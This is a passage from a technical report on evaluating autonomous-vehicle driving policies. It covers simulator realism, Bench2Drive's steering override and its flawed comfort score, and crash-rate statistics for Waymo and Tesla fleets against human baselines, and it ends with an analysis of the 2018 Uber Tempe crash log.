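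The simulated images also have to be realistic in the details that affect how the policy drives. If a simulated pedestrian stands out from the background more clearly than a real one would at dusk, the policy may brake earlier in the test than on the street. Developers of modular systems have a milder version of this problem. Testing a planner with a perfect object list overstates its performance, because on the road it will receive late, missing and misplaced detections. The developers have to add realistic errors to the list, but this is usually much less work than generating every image.

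According to the JRC, developers commonly control costs by running a vast number of scenarios in simple simulators and then repeating a subset in more realistic ones. An end-to-end policy can't run in the simple simulators if they don't produce sensor data. A developer could use a simple object-based planner to find the difficult scenarios and generate images only for those, but this would miss scenarios that are difficult only for the end-to-end policy. The developer should therefore also generate images for some scenarios that the planner handled easily.

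### Hand-built and reconstructed simulators

In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, designers model the streets, vehicles and people. Testers can put a pedestrian behind any van, change the weather and let the car drive wherever the map allows. However, the computer-generated images can differ from real camera images in ways that affect a neural network's output.

Bench2Drive contains 220 CARLA routes, each of which tests one unusual scenario and one driving ability. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight published models on all of them. TFv6, from a family of networks that combine cameras and lidar, had the best results of any model that drove from sensor data, with a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 85.9%. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with access to the simulator's exact scene information, scored 96.6 and succeeded on 91.2% of routes. The small difference suggests that TFv6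 interprets CARLA's images well, but it is little evidence of how TFv6 would interpret real ones. TFv6 failed about one route in seven, but this figure can't be converted into a failure rate per kilometre because the routes are deliberately difficult.

A reconstructed simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real streets. HUGSIM, for example, uses Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs to recorded images. The simulator can then generate views from positions the recording car never occupied. These views look more like real camera images than hand-built graphics do, but they tend to get worse as the simulated car moves further from the recorded path. Rare events are also harder to test, because a pedestrian who wasn't in the recording has to be added artificially.

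A closed-loop simulator can still use an open-loop score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that HUGSIM's score, inherited from NAVSIM, is computed from the trajectory the policy predicted instead of the path the car drove. An assessor should check which of these a reported score is based on.

Results from reconstructed scenes are harder to interpret as measures of overall driving ability. In the WorldEngine tests by Zhu and colleagues, changing the execution interface turned three planners' gains into losses. Each test lasted only four seconds, so the results can't be compared with TFv6's success rate on whole routes.

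### The controller that steered for the model

Most of the models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues studied output a trajectory, so they need a controller to turn it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres ahead on the model's trajectory, and another towards a target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. The designers intended this to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the route-based angle replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames.

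A controller that steers towards a target point on the route can hide errors that a closed-loop test should reveal. If a policy drifts towards the kerb, the controller may steer it back along the route. The controller can also introduce errors that the policy did not make. If the policy swerves around a pedestrian, the controller may replace the sharp turn with a shallower one towards the target point.

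The experiment measured the effect by running UniAD and VAD, another network with intermediate outputs, on a ten-route subset called Dev10. It also included a blind baseline that ignored all sensor data, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target point.

| Test conditions | UniAD driving score | UniAD success rate | VAD driving score | VAD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default controller | 53.42 | 30% | 52.37 | 30% |
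| Steering override removed | 19.76 | 0% | 52.49 | 30% |
| Override removed and target point corrected | 26.06 | 10% | 59.32 | 30% |

The blind baseline scored 48.57 and completed two of the ten routes successfully. UniAD scored less than five points higher under the default settings. Much of UniAD's score evidently came from the controller, while VAD's score hardly changed when the override was removed.

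The third row of the table also includes a new route planner that keeps the target point close to its distance in the training data, usually between 4 and 7 metres ahead of the car. Before this change, UniAD's target was a median of 64.6 metres ahead during the test, and in 13.7% of frames it was behind the car. The navigation command comes from the same point on the route, so a model could receive "turn right" early, begin to turn, and then receive "straight" at the junction. The new planner raised both models' scores, although VAD still received some distant targets after leaving its intended path.

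Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observed that UniAD handled perception and prediction well in CARLA but that its planner made little use of the results. They think this may explain UniAD's low score. Good perception and prediction are therefore not enough to show that the car will drive well.

Ten routes are too few to measure these differences precisely. With both fixes applied, VAD led UniAD by 33 points on Dev10, but by only 8.6 points on the full set of 220 routes. The researchers did not report results for the default controller on the full set, so the size of its effect there is unknown. The override can't have affected the other six models, because none used the default controller, but the researchers did not check whether those models received unfamiliar target points.

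Developers can look for similar problems in their own tests by running a blind baseline. If it scores nearly as well as the policy, the scenarios are too easy or other software is controlling the car. They should also log every command that differs from what the policy proposed. If the real car has a controller or safety check that changes the policy's steering, the simulation should include the same software. Bench2Drive's override is misleading because it is part of the test, not the model.

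### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive's comfort score was flawed in a different way, because it correlated almost perfectly with the share of time the car spent stationary. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of $r = 0.97$ across the eight models. The score divides each route into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable only if every frame stays within nuPlan's limits on acceleration, jerk and rotation.

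They identified four errors in how Bench2Drive had adapted nuPlan's check:

- The code assumed ten measurements a second, but CARLA recorded 20, which doubled every calculated jerk.
- It smoothed the data over seven frames, or about a third of a second. nuPlan uses 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk, so the shorter window left in more noise.
- It compared the yaw rate with the limit for yaw acceleration, without calculating the acceleration.
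- It compared measurements in degrees with limits in radians, making them about 57 times too large.

nuPlan limits yaw rate to 0.95 radians per second, but the code applied the limit as 0.95 degrees per second. This error alone would make a car fail the check on most bends, because at 12 m/s it would exceed the limit on any bend with a radius below about 720 metres. The code also processed each one-second segment separately, which distorted the measurements at the segment edges and could make smooth driving fail.

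Fixing these errors reduced the correlation with stationary time only to 0.66, because a stationary car was still credited with a comfortable segment every second. To remove this advantage, the researchers divided each route into 100 sections of equal length, typically one or two metres, and scored the sections the car drove through. Waiting no longer added to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

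| Model | Driving score | Time stationary | Original comfort score | With errors fixed | Scored by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.6 | 45.7% | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| VAD | 46.2 | 47.6% | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 |
| Orion | 75.3 | 23.1% | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| CaRL | 81.8 | 24.8% | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 32.2% | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 |
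| TFv6 | 94.5 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| PDM-Lite | 96.6 | 20.4% | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 |

The original score ranked VAD and UniAD as the most comfortable models because they got stuck most often. VAD fell sharply under the new score, but UniAD remained second. UniAD's high score doesn't justify choosing it for a taxi service, because it completed few routes successfully.

The low correlation shows only that the new score no longer depends on standing still, as the researchers intended. They also compared comfort with speed relative to surrounding traffic. Faster models were less comfortable under the new score ($r = -0.69$), as one would expect, but with eight models the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The new score still uses nuPlan's thresholds, so it shares their weaknesses as a measure of passenger comfort.

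With the original score, models that drove better appeared less comfortable ($r = -0.73$). With the corrected score, the researchers found no detectable trade-off between comfort and driving score after accounting for speed, although eight models are too few to rule out a weaker one. CaRL, a reinforcement learning policy that reads the simulator's exact data, was the most comfortable for its speed even though its reward had no comfort term. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that strict limits on braking can cause collisions, because a policy can drive smoothly most of the time and still brake hard in an emergency.

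### Showing that a simulator is credible

A simulator's results can differ from a real car's behaviour even when the score is sound. To check for this, developers recreate real drives in the simulator and compare the two. For the van scene, a developer could drive the car towards a dummy pedestrian 20 times on a test track, then simulate each run with the same speed, positions and light.

Suppose the policy starts braking 0.45 seconds after a pedestrian dummy appears on the test track, but 0.30 seconds after a pedestrian appears in the simulator. At 40 km/h, the real car travels an extra 1.7 metres before it starts to brake. If the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops one metre short of the pedestrian, the real car, braking equally hard, would hit her at about 10 km/h. The developer then has to make the simulator more realistic or count a simulated stop as a pass only if it leaves enough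 distance to cover the extra travel. UN Regulation No. 171 recommends that manufacturers estimate the uncertainty in their results and add safety margins to match.

A simulator can match real stopping distances even when its models are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. If the simulated pedestrian is too easy to see but the simulated brakes are too weak, the car may still stop in the right place. The same simulator could be badly wrong in rain or at another speed. Regulation 171 therefore suggests validating the sensor models, the vehicle model and the environment separately as well as together.

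To measure the gap between real and simulated sensor data, the developer can generate an image from the same position as a real camera, run the policy on both images, and compare the plans. Counting the pixels that differ is less useful because the count doesn't show whether the plan would change. A slightly wrong sky colour changes thousands of pixels but probably doesn't affect the plan. Removing a pedestrian's feet from under a van changes very few pixels but could delay braking. The small drop in score on NAVSIM v2's rendered images is an average over many scenes, so it could hide a serious error in how pedestrians are rendered.

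The gap in behaviour includes everything that happens after the policy receives the image. Regulation 171 suggests comparing the car's position, speed and acceleration over time, its time to collision, and the moment it starts braking. The developer should compare the spread of these values as well as their averages, because one late reaction in a hundred may cause a collision. The developer should also compare simulated road users with real ones in a similar way, including how closely drivers follow and how often pedestrians stop at the kerb.

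Developers of end-to-end systems have to repeat these comparisons more often than developers of modular stacks. After retraining, a flaw in the simulated images may affect the network's output when it didn't before, even though the simulator hasn't changed. In a modular stack, retraining the planner doesn't affect how perception responds to those images.

An independent assessor can make the comparison more convincing by choosing some of the cases. Euro NCAP (2025), the European car safety rating programme, does this in its crash avoidance tests. The manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests, then uses it to predict the car's ratings across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP physically tests the car in a random selection of those conditions, so a manufacturer that tuned its simulator to match only a few known tests would risk being caught. The same approach would suit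 end-to-end policies, whose failures are hard to predict from how they behave in similar cases.

### What the UN rules ask for

The UN's June 2026 rules require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", as UN News (2026) put it, but do not set a minimum level of realism. Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that under the draft rules, a simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk. Manufacturers must document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London's company sells simulators, but the JRC makes a good case that there are too many kinds of simulator for one set of numerical thresholds to suit them all.

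The JRC also warns that validation against real tests is not enough by itself, since it covers a limited range of conditions and real data can be hard to obtain. Its guidance for the EU's 2022 regulation adds that developers must control which version of the simulator they use, describe its purpose and limits, and verify that the code does what they intended. The mistakes in Bench2Drive's comfort score show why verifying the code matters, since more realistic images in CARLA would not have fixed a confusion between degrees and radians.

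The UN drafters paid particular attention to where a simulator is invalid. Two weeks before the June vote, a proposed amendment summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the robotaxi service, the documented scope might cover only dry roads, speeds up to 50 km/h and positions within two metres of a recorded path. Passing a simulated test in heavy rain would then not count in the policy's favour, but a failure would still be worth investigating because it might be caused by a real weakness in the policy.

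UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers simulation credibility. Under one proposed passage, assessors could run their own confirmatory tests virtually, including tests outside the ODD, but should stay within what the simulator can credibly represent. The simulator's limits are separate from the ODD. Snow may be outside the robotaxi's ODD, but an assessor could still test how the car responds to it if the developer has validated the simulator for snow.

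ISO is finalising a standard for assessing virtual test environments, both open-loop and closed-loop. It will not cover the validation of individual sensor models, which are especially important for end-to-end policies. Developers of these policies will need separate evidence that the simulated cameras, radar and lidar are realistic enough for the network they are testing.

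## Testing on tracks and public roads

Road testing uses real camera images, brakes and tyres, so nobody has to show that a simulator is realistic. But serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs years of driving to prove that it has few of them. A supervising driver also prevents many of the crashes that would reveal a weakness in the policy.

### From the test track to driverless operation

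A track test repeats one scenario under controlled conditions. For the van scene, engineers can launch a soft dummy from behind a parked van at the same moment in every run and measure where the car stops. This tests the whole system, from camera lens to brake discs, but only over a small number of runs. If the car stops in time in all of 20 runs, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

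An end-to-end policy may also react to things that only a track has, such as an otherwise empty road or the platform that carries the dummy. If the policy outputs only a trajectory, engineers have to vary the dummy, the background and the light to see whether the car still brakes.

Track tests are good at exposing a weak system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source modular stack, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The stack demonstrated six of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

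Fixed routes on public roads are a compromise between control and realism. Tesla drove set routes in six European cities and counted more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, crossings and roundabouts. Its supervised system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical event on any route.

In silent running, often called shadow mode, a human drives while the policy plans without controlling the car. Software compares the policy's plan with the human's driving and saves the moments when they disagree. If the human brakes for the van and the policy plans to continue at 40 km/h, engineers get a recording of a probable failure without risk to the pedestrian. A developer with many customer cars can search millions of kilometres of driving for rare scenes this way.

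Silent running is still an open-loop test, so it can't reveal errors that build up, such as a drift towards the kerb. Many disagreements between the policy and the human driver are also harmless, such as a different choice of lane, and the comparison misses any hazard that both overlook. With a modular stack, engineers can also compare the object list with what the sensors detected a second later.

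In supervised driving, the policy controls the car, so its errors affect what it sees next and other road users react to it. Only driverless operation directly measures how often the system crashes without a supervisor. Remote staff may still help the car, so an assessor has to find out whether they only give advice or actually drive.

### How much driving a rate requires

Suppose a car has crashes of some kind at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, independently of one another. The chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no crashes, set this chance to 5%:

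$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ kilometres with no events, the developer can be 95% confident that the event rate $\lambda$ is below about $3/n$ per kilometre. If one event occurs, the bound rises to $4.74/n$, which is the solution of $e^{-\lambda n}(1+\lambda n) = 0.05$ for $\lambda$.

The example robotaxi service had a target of 1.6 deaths per billion kilometres and a matching limit of 32 serious injuries. Injury crashes of any severity are far more common. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.93 per million kilometres, in the cities it studied. The table gives the distance the service would have to drive to show that it is below each rate, with the time its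 500 cars would take in brackets.

| Events during the test | Upper bound | Deaths | Serious injuries | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/n$ | 1.9 billion km (34 years) | 94 million km (1.7 years) | 3.2 million km (22 days) |
| 1 | $4.74/n$ | 3.0 billion km (54 years) | 148 million km (2.7 years) | 5.1 million km (34 days) |
| 2 | $6.30/n$ | 3.9 billion km (72 years) | 197 million km (3.6 years) | 6.8 million km (45 days) |

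One death adds 20 years to the test, whoever caused it. The developer should expect at least one death even if the policy is good, because a policy with half the target death rate has only a 22% chance of completing the shortest test without one.

The calculation assumes that the policy stays the same for 34 years, which no developer would accept. Retraining an end-to-end network can change any of its behaviour, so the developer needs other evidence, such as repeated simulations, before counting kilometres driven by the old version towards the new one.

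### Disengagements and hidden failures

A disengagement occurs when the supervising driver takes over or the system hands back control. Companies and journalists often use the average distance between disengagements to measure progress because it is easy to calculate and gives numbers of a convenient size. However, this distance depends heavily on when drivers are told to take over. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy and another tells them to wait until a collision is likely, the same driving policy might average 200 kilometres between takeovers at the first company and 2,000 at the second. Moving the test from city streets to a motorway would also increase the distance.

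A simple count of safety-driver interventions gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a hesitant lane change. Worse, ranking companies by this count rewards those whose drivers wait longest to intervene, which makes testing more dangerous.

Driver takeovers are useful as cases to investigate. Engineers can recreate each one in a simulator without the driver's action and see whether the driving policy would have hit something.

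Collision rates from supervised driving can be just as misleading. In an invented example, a policy makes 20 errors per million kilometres that would each cause a collision, and drivers catch 98% of them. The observed rate is 0.4 collisions per million kilometres, one-fiftieth of the rate the policy would have alone. If the next version makes only 10 such errors, but drivers have grown used to a reliable car and catch 95%, the observed rate rises to 0.5. Supervised driving has become slightly more dangerous even though the policy makes half as many errors. Someone who has only the collision rate cannot separate the change in the policy from the change in the drivers.

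### The US crash reporting order

Most public evidence on American fleets comes from the crash reports that NHTSA has required from named companies since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes where the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, so the data include crashes where the driver took over at the last moment.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current thresholds for reporting crashes. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, deploys an airbag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For an ADS, they must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle is towed away. ADS operators must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck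 something. Companies don't have to file these monthly reports for supervised systems, so a supervised car denting a parked van doesn't appear in the data.

These thresholds date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, ADS operators had to report almost any contact, so a drop in reports after that date does not by itself mean that the cars improved. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its authority to collect the reports for another three years. After reviewing 14 public comments, NHTSA kept the order's requirements unchanged and said it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

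The order does not require companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report it by month, location and type of operation, because without it researchers cannot calculate a crash rate. NHTSA declined to add it, saying the order is an early warning of defects and "not currently a program designed to support normalized" comparisons. That is a fair description of its purpose, but outsiders can therefore calculate rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which does not require mileage. This method can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of rear-end crashes, but it cannot detect that a fleet has twice as many crashes of every type.

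### Matching a human baseline

Human crash figures come mainly from police reports and need several adjustments before they can be fairly compared with a robotaxi fleet's. The simplest is to use the same unit. Waymo notes that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

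Road type and location strongly affect how a robotaxi fleet's crash rate compares with that of human drivers. Motorways have few injury crashes per mile, so both Waymo and the IIHS exclude them from the human data when the robotaxis did not drive on motorways. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet with the same rate in both cities could be far better than human drivers in San Francisco but no better in Phoenix.

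People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to police, so it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this. Without that correction, its reported reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which need less correction.

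Teoh and colleagues adjusted the robotaxi data instead. They read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Only 22% of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 possibly met that test. This method is subjective, but it avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report.

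### Waymo's driverless record

In September, Waymo (2026) announced its latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. They include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit while in traffic, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
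| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (3, 183 and 80). They cover only chance variation in those counts, not error in the human benchmark. The serious-injury result is the most sensitive to missing data, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

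Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. With so few expected, Waymo's rate would be statistically significantly lower only if its cars had been involved in no more than one fatal crash, regardless of fault.

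The independent IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with less data. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes that someone might have reported to the police, a rate 68% below the rate for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. The IIHS estimated a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the whole urban area, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Under-reporting explains a factor of only 1.5, so most of the difference presumably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense, dangerous streets. This weighting is reasonable but has a large effect on the result. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower than the IIHS's human estimate.

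Injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Rear-end crashes are a useful check on harsh braking. The IIHS found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although that difference was not statistically significant. If Waymo cars braked for no reason much more often than people do, other drivers should have rear-ended them more often than human-driven cars.

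A crash rate doesn't show what caused the crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off, which was not caused by the driving software.

These comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's service is safer than human driving on these streets, at least for injuries.

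Waymo's crash figures are much weaker evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving than for the safety of its own service, because its jointly trained model also reports objects and road layout, and a separate layer in the car checks its plans. The figures also combine every software release since driverless service began, without showing how much of the mileage belongs to each design. They can't show that a single network without those checks would be equally safe.

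### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla describes its system as an end-to-end network, and no other company has reported nearly as much driving with one. Almost all of those miles had a responsible driver at the wheel. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) give these figures from the company:

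| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

The eightfold advantage over the US average is the least reliable comparison. Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and dismisses Tesla's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". Tesla's count relies on airbags or similar restraints deploying, while its US average counts vehicles in crashes from which at least one car was towed. A car towed with a broken wheel but no deployed airbags would count in the US average but probably not in Tesla's figure. Tesla also lacked separate national figures for highways and other roads, so it split the US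 average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet.

Tesla replies that the comparison with its own manually driven cars is more direct, and that errors in the national data could push the average either way. The first point is correct, and that comparison reduces the advantage from eightfold to about 2.4 times. On each type of road, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven cars with active safety features. But it acknowledges that these figures do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Drivers may switch the system off in a snowstorm or before a difficult junction, in which case some of the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

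The number of collisions itself looks plausible. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbags deployed in NHTSA reports from January to September 2026. Drive Tesla Canada reported that the system was driven more than 20 million miles a day early in the year. Together, these figures imply roughly one such crash every 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's own figure. The dispute is therefore mostly about the baseline and the driver's contribution. In a letter, Senator Markey's office also challenges Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes", which rests on a revised method.

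In Europe, Tesla reported no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres driven with its supervised system up to late July 2026, and 88 in 429.3 million kilometres driven manually (EVWire, 2026). By the $3/n$ rule, the supervised rate was below 0.072 per million kilometres, about a third of the manual rate of 0.205. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but drivers' choices about when to use the system could explain part of it. Tesla's European engineering fleet provides weaker evidence, because its 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla blamed on the system are compatible with up to 3.8 such collisions per million miles.

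These results support the claim that drivers and the system together are safer than the same drivers alone in the same cars, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began running robotaxis without a safety monitor in January 2026. In July, its head of AI said that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that meant no injury crashes, the upper bound would be 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the human rate in the IIHS study. By Motorhead's count, Tesla had reported six driverless crashes for May and June alone, so "notable" evidently excludes some crashes that the company must report.

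The newsletter Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles to the end of September, including one that put someone in hospital. Fifteen of them happened in August and September, but mileage was growing several times over in those months, so crashes per mile seem to have fallen since the spring, although the newsletter argues that the robotaxis became less safe. The total is also hard to compare with police reports of human drivers' crashes, because the crash-reporting order includes minor bumps. One injury crash in two million miles is below the human average of about three over that distance, but the upper bound is 2.4 per million miles, or nearly five over the same distance, so the record is too short to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

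Remote driving further complicates crash counts. In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January, a remote operator was steering the car, although Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox. Those five crashes were not driving errors by the network, but in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A count of the network's own collisions would leave out those failures.

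Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of its supervised software, so their record is the closest public evidence on an end-to-end policy driving alone. Tesla has also started carrying paying passengers in a few driverless Cybercabs in Austin, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. Wayve, whose system is also end-to-end, launched its London service within hours of the Cybercab launch. Both services are too new for their crash rates to mean much.

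### Measuring comfort on the road

A car's inertial measurement unit can record acceleration and rotation during every stop and bend. Engineers have to correct the signal for slopes, because on a 5% gradient a parked car registers about 0.5 m/s² along its length. They also need to state where the sensor was and how they filtered its output. A sensor fixed to the chassis doesn't measure how the seat amplifies or absorbs motion, so a smaller sample of rides should also have one on the seat.

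Developers should separate results by road type and, on supervised rides, by whether the driver or the policy was in control. Otherwise, a driver who brakes gently before the policy can brake hard will make the policy look smoother than it is.

Tesla publishes one of the few large comparisons of this kind. Its supervised system had 83–95% fewer harsh acceleration events and 55–75% fewer events with lateral acceleration of at least 3 m/s² than its manually driven cars with active safety features. The company cites the second result in its request for exemption from a European limit on lateral acceleration. The system seems to drive more gently than Tesla owners do, although the owners may have driven manually on different roads or when they were in a hurry. The 3 m/s² threshold is also high, since De Winkel's participants rated sideways pushes as terrible at less than 2 m/s². A car could take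 every bend at 2.5 m/s² and record no lateral events.

Sensors can't detect nausea or unease, so developers also have to ask passengers. A star rating at the end of a ride also reflects the price, the wait and the state of the seats, so a short question about braking, cornering or sickness is more informative. A button that passengers press when something feels wrong lets engineers match the complaint to the recorded motion. Developers should survey a random sample of riders, including people who have stopped using the service. Otherwise, average ratings may rise only because those who felt sick have left.

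To show that fewer than one in 20 passengers become nauseated while reading for half an hour, a developer needs to test about 60 passengers if none become nauseated, or just over 90 if one does. A small trial lasting a few days is therefore enough to determine whether a system meets a comfort limit like this, as long as the passengers resemble the people who will use the service.

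## Finding the cause of a failure

When a test or a crash exposes a failure, engineers need to know its cause before they can fix it or judge whether it will happen again. Fault attribution means finding which part, input or training choice was responsible. Engineers can often trace an error from one module to the next in a modular stack, but with an end-to-end policy they usually have to experiment on the network and infer the cause from the results.

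### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber's modular software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's log. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds:

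| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
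| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 63 km/h.

Investigators used the log to trace the failure to specific design rules. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Once it placed her in the car's path, another rule suppressed braking for a second in case the emergency was a false alarm. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the impact.

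Calculations from the car's recorded speeds indicate that the late prediction of the pedestrian's path mattered more than the suppressed braking. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, so even if the car had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 35 km/h. If the software had predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was 48 metres away, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either original limit.

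Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. This software labelled her correctly and predicted her path, so the simulation doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

### The same crash with an end-to-end policy

Suppose an end-to-end policy had driven the car and hit her in the same way. The log would contain camera images, the car's speed, the route instruction and a series of planned trajectories. It could also include the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute to produce a plan. A layer that describes the surroundings on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, with 256 numbers in each, produces more than ten million activations per frame. Engineers have no list showing which of these numbers represent a pedestrian.

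Even a change of speed is harder to interpret in an end-to-end log. The Tempe car slowed from 72 to 65 km/h shortly before the crash, and its modular log shows that it was preparing for a right turn. Without that information, an investigator could easily mistake the slowing for a late reaction to the pedestrian.

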